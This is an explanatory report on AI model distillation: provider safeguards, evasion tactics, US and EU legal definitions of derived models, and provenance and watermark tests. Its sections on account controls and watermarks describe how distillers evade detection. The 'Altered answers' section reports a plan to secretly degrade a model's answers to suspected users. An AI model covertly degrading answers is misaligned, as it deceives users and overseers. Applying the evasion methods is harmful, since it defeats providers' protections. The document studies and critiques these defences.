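The first controls apply when a customer signs up. The developer can check the customer's identity and payment details, refuse customers from certain countries, and ban certain uses in its terms of service. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal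 tools and compared Claude's coding, writing and answers to safety-related prompts with those of its own models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry and improves safety.

A ban on competitors can block useful safety comparisons as well as copying. Identity checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and a regional ban shuts out everyone in the region, including people with no interest in copying a model. An organised distiller has less trouble, because it can open accounts under false names or use someone else's.

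### Watching how customers use the service

Once an account is open, the developer can look for use that resembles data collection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs in the September advisory from three US agencies. These signs include accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, groups of accounts that act in coordination, and sudden changes in identifying data.

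Developers have to compare accounts because a single account may make few requests. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). Over three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many programmers make. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its data collection with ordinary requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. The network's prompts still stood out because they were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few skills.

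Some honest customers' usage looks like distillation. For example, a company that tests its software with an AI agent around the clock sends thousands of similar prompts. If the developer sets its thresholds low enough to catch careful distillers, it will also interrupt customers like this one. Monitoring also means analysing customers' requests, which a business with confidential data may not accept.

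### Hidden reasoning and Anthropic's autumn measures

Developers can also withhold the chain of thought, which is especially useful to a distiller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of the reasoning in its o-series models and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

Summaries of a model's reasoning make it harder for honest users to check its work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a summary can leave out important steps and include claims that were not in the original reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is also not fully reliable, since outsiders have sometimes exposed text that developers meant to conceal.

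Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter control that the company added in autumn 2026. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with each new request so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error. Customers can instead have the API drop the block, so that Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

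A related rule ties each block to the account that created it, so a distiller cannot simply move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. The two rules cover different models:

| Claude model | Check applies to API accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Check applies to older API accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
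| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The exemption for older accounts leaves a gap on four of the six models and gives distillers a reason to buy existing accounts. Anthropic's documentation also describes a restriction on switching between models, which prevents earlier Claude models from reading reasoning from Fable 5.1.

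These rules can break honest customers' software. Many programs shorten a long conversation as it grows, or add a tool halfway through, and both change the text before a thinking block. Developers have to rewrite these programs using methods Anthropic supports, or let the API drop the reasoning. Dropping it can make Claude write many more tokens. People who use Claude through Anthropic's apps don't need to do anything.

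On October 12, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards had left distillers extracting 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The safeguards include two classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning, and a system that links accounts by their wording, payment methods and timing, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic sometimes bans a network within two hours of a campaign's start.

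The 90 to 99 percent figure comes from Anthropic itself, and no independent auditor has checked it. As KultureGeek points out, it covers only Anthropic's own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to notice. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the company admits it does not know how long the defences will hold.

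If a distiller would otherwise have collected 20 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90 percent cut leaves 2 billion, about half of what DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, and a 99 percent cut leaves 200 million. Either cut would make it harder to copy a broad set of abilities, but a developer that wants one narrow skill may need only a few hundred good examples. These percentages don't include Claude's ordinary answers, which a distiller can still train on.

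Anthropic reports that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of honest requests, but honest requests could still make up a large share of those blocked. If one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the filters catch nearly all of these, they would block about 1,000 attempts and up to 1,000 honest requests in every million. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude writes no answer. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but honest customers may also be charged for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also claims to have given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, according to Clubic.

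### Altered answers

A developer can also give a suspected distiller worse answers. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's system card that it would subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed to target "frontier LLM development", and that users would not see this happening. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and critics feared it would hinder academic research.

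Researchers also objected that someone who got poor results from Fable could not tell whether the model was weak or the safeguard had altered its answers. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within days and switched to a visible safeguard, which has Claude Opus 4.8 answer suspected distillation requests and notifies the customer. Distillers may find a visible safeguard easier to probe, and WinBuzzer notes that this one may also flag more legitimate requests while Anthropic improves its classifiers.

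Three months later, US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) recommended the secret version. Their advisory proposes that companies give suspected distillers less reasoning, vary the style of answers, or send requests to a weaker model without notice. But the agencies also report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may discover the change. Honest customers are less likely to run these checks. If the developer wrongly suspects one, that customer may unknowingly put bad code into a product.

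### Text that teaches a student less

Researchers have looked for ways to protect every answer without having to identify distillers first. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token. A small stand-in for the student estimates how much each possible token would harm a model trained on it. In simplified form, the teacher then picks tokens using an adjusted score:

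adjusted score = teacher's logit + λ × estimated harm to the student

When two tokens are about equally probable, the teacher usually picks the one more harmful to the student. The developer sets the strength of this preference, λ. At zero, the teacher writes normally, and higher values do more damage to both the student and the answer. At moderate settings, student models lost about 40 percent of their accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems, while the teacher lost about 20 percent, according to Libon and colleagues. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost that much accuracy. The method can also produce ungrammatical text full of repeated words, and the real student may differ from the stand-in used to estimate the harm.

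Hartman and colleagues propose TraceGuard, a lighter approach that needs no stand-in for the student. They show mathematically that a defence is easier to detect the more tokens it changes, so TraceGuard disrupts only a few important sentences, where the model makes a plan or expresses doubt about its reasoning, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". It finds these sentences by looking for common words that mark a change of direction.

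Student models trained on reasoning altered by TraceGuard did worse than those trained on the original, and the changes were about as hard to detect as those made by antidistillation sampling. TraceGuard does not change the final answer, so the teacher model loses no accuracy, but users who read the reasoning see a damaged version. The method is useful only to developers that show their models' reasoning, and the leading American companies mostly avoid doing so.

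*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that controls the random numbers a model uses to pick its tokens, without changing the quality of the text. It computes these numbers from a secret key, the meaning of the request, and how many similar requests the account has made. An account that asks the same question twice gets two independent answers, as it would without the defence. But when two accounts ask similar questions for the first time, both get the same random numbers, so their answers tend to be alike. A distiller with many accounts therefore pays for many near-duplicates.

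The effect is clearest in a simplified version with no prompts, where each account just asks for samples. If a distiller has K accounts and each makes T requests, the gap between the student's error on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to:

1 ÷ √(K × T)

With the defence, every account receives the same T samples, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to:

1 ÷ √T

Fifty accounts that each make 1,000 requests would normally collect 50,000 different samples. Under the defence, they collect only 1,000 different samples, each repeated 50 times, which makes the limit on the gap about seven times (√50) higher.

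With real prompts, the loss depends on how varied the distiller's questions are, because accounts that ask about different things do not get matching answers. Diao and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and found that three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse on mathematics and coding. The method does not harm an honest user with one account. Team members who use separate accounts might notice that their answers are suspiciously similar.

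This defence also works well with usage monitoring. A distiller could avoid duplicates by sending everything through one account, but an account that busy is easy to spot.

### Measuring whether a defence works

In June 2026, Libon and colleagues argued that claims about such defences mean little unless they specify what the distiller can do. They propose describing this in three parts:

- **Query budget:** the total number of requests the distiller can make.
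- **Data budget:** the number of different prompts it has.
- **Interface profile:** what the service lets customers send, how the provider processes the answer, and what it returns.

Prompts and requests are separate budgets because good prompts can be harder to get than more requests. A distiller with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 requests can ask each question four times and keep the best answer. In most tests of defences, the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

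Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 arithmetic problems. Before training the student, they deleted the repetitive passages that the defence often produces. This required no extra requests and no knowledge of how the defence works, but it raised the student's accuracy well above the level first reported. The 40 percent loss is therefore a poor guide to how the defence would perform against any competent distiller, who would clean the data.

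A defence may fail on services that let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, even if it works on services that don't. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence could be worse than none if companies and lawmakers rely on it and neglect better protection.

The same objection applies to Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 percent. It describes the distillers Anthropic faced in early autumn, when the safeguards were new. Those with money and skilled engineers have since had time to adapt.

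### Keeping a model off the market

A developer can also decline to sell a model to the public. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With fewer customers, a developer can check each one more carefully and notice unusual use sooner.

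Restricting access to a model protects less than it appears to if a closely related model is public. For example, the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so someone distilling Fable could copy most ordinary skills, such as coding, and would miss mainly the dangerous material that its classifiers blocked.

Keeping a model entirely private is the surest protection against distillation, but hospitals, small firms and university researchers then go without it, and the developer gives up revenue that would help pay for the next model. Delaying the release for a short time does less harm and still gives the developer a head start, since distillers cannot collect any of the model's text until it is released.

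### Ways around account controls

Resellers are the most obvious gap in these limits. Chinese developers use a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models and hide the requests' origin. Anthropic can close an account but cannot easily reach the business that opened it.

Cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, make distillation campaigns harder to detect. A distiller can send some requests to Anthropic directly and others through Amazon and Google, so that none of the three sees an unusual number. Some aggregators also automatically remove identifying data from requests. Providers would have to combine their records to detect such a campaign, but customers may not want providers to share information about how they use AI.

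A company can also get around a regional ban by opening accounts through a subsidiary in a country where the service is sold. A developer can check who owns its customers as well as where they are, but ownership is harder to verify than an address, and a strict ownership rule would exclude foreign offices that have nothing to do with training models.

A distiller may not need an account if it can buy other people's conversations. A reseller can save every request and answer that passes through its servers. Many users also post their conversations online. Tying encrypted reasoning to an account protects the reasoning in a leaked conversation, but not the visible answers.

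Finally, if a distilled model's weights are published, other developers can build on it, and banning accounts cannot reverse this. In October, Anthropic accused Z.AI of trying to distil from Claude while developing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Any skills GLM-5.3 did gain from Claude are now available to developers who never had a Claude account. A single successful distiller can spread a model's skills this way, so output controls have to stop nearly every capable distiller that plans to publish its weights.

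### What the US government has done

In a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that this plan would worry Chinese developers much.

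Kratsios also argued that models built by distillation may not keep up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for future models, which would need new text from newer teachers, but a student model that is already trained keeps what it has learned even if its developer loses every account.

That same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed stronger action in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract abilities from American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, or sanctioning them under a 1977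 law on economic emergencies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill against AI model theft without objection, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Critics objected to its broad definition of distillation and to its public list of offenders, which could rest on accusations from AI companies without independent evidence. They asked for a public government summary of the evidence in each case and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. The request for evidence is reasonable because the companies that detect distillation also compete with the developers they accuse.

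The Commerce Department intervened more directly in June with a directive that briefly suspended access to Fable and Mythos. Such an order stops distillation through the accounts it covers while it lasts, but it also interrupts the work of honest customers.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked companies to detect suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Sharing information would do the most to close the gaps between platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing so with one another by April, but the advisory would extend this to the companies that resell access to their models.

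A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on October 22. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are written, but no deadline for writing them.

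Neither bill penalises anyone directly. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to pursue Entity List sanctions against Chinese developers implicated in distillation.

### Whether restricting chips would do more

Lambert objects that restricting chips would slow Chinese developers more than restricting distillation would. In Interconnects, he writes that distillation's benefits are very uneven. A developer that lacks a full training pipeline for some skill can improve enormously with a little data from the best model and catch up much faster. But he considers most distillation fairly harmless, because developers mostly use other models to process and refine data they already have, and many models can do that work.

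The comparison of inputs in the discussion of compute supports him. A developer can find substitutes for much of Claude's text, but not for chips. Stopping distillation would make some skills slower and more expensive to acquire, while a serious chip shortage would hold back nearly everything the developer does.

Chip controls also have gaps, since a developer can rent computing power in another country. They also make distillation more attractive, because a developer with few chips has more to gain from training on a teacher model's outputs, which saves compute. A government that restricts chips therefore has some reason to restrict distillation as well, even if Lambert is right about which matters more. However, output controls can affect anyone who uses the model, whereas chip controls mainly affect companies that build or rent large data centres.

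## How laws define a derived model

Controls on chips and accounts apply to companies and customers, but a rule about models has to specify when a derived model still counts as the original, because fine-tuning, conversion and distillation all produce a new set of weights. Most definitions written since 2025 depend on how much compute went into the model.

An example shows how they work. Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which its developer pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. The company converts the model to linear attention using 700 million tokens, then fine-tunes all the weights on 4 billion tokens of answers from a closed frontier model. It keeps the new weights secret and sells access in the US and Europe. Pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company adds:

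6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4.7 × 10^9) ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 0.03 percent of the base model's compute. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, it costs about $1,250.

### Closed weights as an export

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, created a control on model weights, item 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exporters needed a licence for any destination, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency chose weights because architectures and code are often public, and reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights.

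The US AI Diffusion Rule's definition of weights produced abroad with controlled American chips included any that someone had "further trained or modified" after the original training, for example by fine-tuning or quantization, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A fine-tuned copy of a controlled model therefore remained controlled, however little the fine-tuning cost. Open-weight models were exempt, but a closed model derived from one could fall under the rule, only if its developer had added more than a set amount of training.

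The company's model would not have been covered because its total compute, including the base model's pre-training, is about one twenty-ninth of the 10^26 threshold. The closed teacher may well have been above the threshold, but the student is not a modified copy of it. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the count included later fine-tuning but left out the work of collecting and curating training data. A developer might well classify buying a teacher's answers as part of that work.

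The rule also allowed approved foreign data centres to offer access to AI models through an API, and to fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25 percent of the number of operations used to train it originally. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If the weights could leak through an interface within six months, operators could use only a narrow, secured API.

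Limiting how fast an interface can release data protects weights much better than it protects abilities. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, so an interface would have to release about 127 kilobytes a second to leak it in six months. At that rate, four billion tokens of text, which fill only 16 gigabytes at about four bytes each, would get out in a day and a half.

Companies never had to comply with item 4E091. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

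### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this is the case if the modifier uses more than a third as much compute as the original developer spent on training, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked 27*.

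For the company in the example, a third of the original compute is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 trillion tokens of further training. The company used 4.7 billion tokens, so it does not become a provider under this test. The teacher's compute does not count because the company modified only the open model.

A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The lower figure, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is still 37 times what the company used.

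The test does cover heavy further training. Cursor says it used about three times the base model's compute to train Composer 2, which is about nine times the threshold. A modifier that exceeds the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

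The result also depends on who does the training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, however much there is. But if three other companies in turn each added 30 percent of the original compute, on a literal reading none of them would become a provider, even though the final model would contain nearly twice as much training as the first. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, so a court could decide such a case differently.

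### California's sum and New York's deleted clause

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The EU instead compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model.

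This difference matters most for very large open models. Suppose someone publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a small firm fine-tunes it for an afternoon. Under the EU test, the change would be too small to count. On a literal reading of SB 53, the firm now has a frontier model, because the total, including the original training, is above the law's threshold. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

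New York's RAISE Act originally went further. As the legislature passed it in 2025, it defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

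Even this version would not have covered the company in the example. The company spent $1,250 on its own work, and adding the cost of pre-training the base model, $4.8 million under the earlier assumptions, would bring the total to just under $5 million. The clause was aimed at large developers that made smaller versions of frontier models.

Under the final text of New York's RAISE Act, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it meets the compute threshold itself. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment deleted both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold for models, and replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*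 (2026).

### The Senate's list of methods

A defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), uses a different kind of definition. Its Section 1651, "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", extends to models derived by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging (combining the weights of several models into one).

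A definition that lists methods can cover a derived model however little it cost to make. The company's model would qualify twice, because it was fine-tuned from the open model and distilled from the closed one. But this would matter only if the prohibition covered one of those two models. The list does not include architecture conversion, though nearly every conversion method ends with fine-tuning or distillation.

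The section is not yet law. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 15, 2026, and a month later *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) still compared separate House and Senate versions. Congress could drop or rewrite the section before passing a final bill.

| Rule | When a derived model counts | The example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export item 4E091 | It is a modified copy of controlled weights, or passes the compute limits itself | Not covered | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
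| EU guidelines | The modification used over a third of the original compute | Not covered | Published in 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Original training plus modifications exceed 10^26 operations | Not covered | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, original RAISE Act | It is a distilled frontier model costing over $5 million | Not covered | Amended in March 2026 |
| New York, final RAISE Act | Same compute test as California | Not covered | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
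| Senate bill, section 1651 | Its maker fine-tuned, distilled, quantized or merged a prohibited model | Covered if the base or teacher is prohibited | Reported by committee in June 2026 |

H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, targets the people who extract a model's abilities, so it does not need to classify the model they build.

### What a compute count leaves out

Regulators have good reasons to count compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which abilities are dangerous. BIS considered it a reasonable proxy for performance, and it often is for models trained from scratch.

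The compute proxy fails for derived models because someone else did most of the computation behind them. California's method counts the compute used to train the base model but not the teacher, the model whose outputs the derived model was trained on. Epoch AI's estimates for models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 show that this omission can be large. Epoch estimates that R1 itself took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the American thresholds.

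Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would overcorrect. It would rank the smallest R1 student above R1, even though the student is far weaker. It would also be hard to decide how much of a teacher's text is enough to count, since most new models have learned from web pages that contain some AI-written answers. A regulator that cares about what a model can do would learn more by testing it. A rule based on ancestry is easier to justify when the concern is the source itself, as with a ban on certain developers' models in military systems, but someone would still have to prove the ancestry.

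### Evidence in the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning is easy to detect for anyone who holds both sets of weights. A simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For two random lists of n numbers, it typically differs from zero by about:

1 ÷ √n

A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million weights, so unrelated matrices should have a similarity of around 0.0002. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 1 percent of its overall size, its similarity to the original stays above 0.999.

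Someone who wants to hide the copying can reorder the units inside each layer, which scrambles the rows and columns of the weight matrices without changing what the model does. Better tests match the units before comparing them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Its basic tests give an exact p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much similarity as observed if the two models had been trained independently.

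Conversion weakens this evidence, because the new attention layers may have no counterpart in the original. Conversion usually keeps the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights in a typical dense model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for altered architectures. It compares how units respond to inputs. The test identified the layers that Mistral 7B shares with StripedHyena-7B, a model that replaces some attention with another kind of layer, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first test, it does not give exact p-values.

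In the example, this test would probably link the company's model to its open base, which the company was free to use. It would not detect the use of the closed teacher, because the company's model contains none of the teacher's weights.

### Evidence in behavior

If a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret, an investigator can only send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and measures whether they produce the same next tokens more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models.

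Those rates are good enough to start an investigation but weak grounds for a penalty, especially when derived models are rare. Suppose a test finds 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If 500 out of 1,000 models are derived, it flags 425 correctly and 10 wrongly. If only 20 are derived, it flags 17 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

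A developer with records of its own training can get stronger evidence. Language models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, and fine-tuned versions inherit this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) reports a test for this pattern on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of a match that strong in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. The test needs token probabilities, which many services no longer return.

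These tests look for a shared base model. Identifying a teacher is harder, because the student learned only from text. A student may call itself by its teacher's name, as Kimi K3 did, but it could have learned that from the web. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a short list of candidates. Shared phrases were unreliable, but patterns of grammar, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. This method cannot identify a teacher that isn't on the list.

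An owner could also give its model a hidden trait and look for the trait in suspected students. Subliminal-learning experiments by Tang and colleagues in 2026 suggest that a test flagging only students that show the trait more strongly than any untreated model would miss 3 percent of students that share the teacher's base model, but 86 percent of those from another model family. Most students of closed models would be in the second group.

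### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's owner deliberately adds to its text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half, the "green" tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text also learns to favour green tokens.

Suppose the owner collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student. An unrelated model would use about 5,000 green tokens, with a typical variation of 50. If the student uses 5,200, the excess is four times the typical variation. An excess that large would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked text with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the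 watermark.

That sensitivity is a problem for a legal test, because a developer whose web data happened to contain many watermarked answers could fail it without ever opening an account. The owner also holds the watermark key, so a court would probably want an independent expert to repeat the test.

A deliberate distiller can remove the pattern. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) shows that this can be done by paraphrasing the teacher's text before training, or by cancelling the inherited preference as the trained student writes. The second method kept what the student had learned. Paraphrasing takes little compute. A 7-billion-parameter open model uses about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP to read and rewrite 4 billion tokens, an eighth of the compute that the company in the example used.

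Records may therefore be better evidence of distillation than the finished model. The teacher's owner has logs of requests and payments, and the student's developer has its training data. The section after 1651 in the Senate bill is headed "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". In manufacturing, a bill of materials is a list of a product's components. A supplier that had to list its base models and teachers could still lie, but an investigator would have a specific statement to check against the logs and training data.
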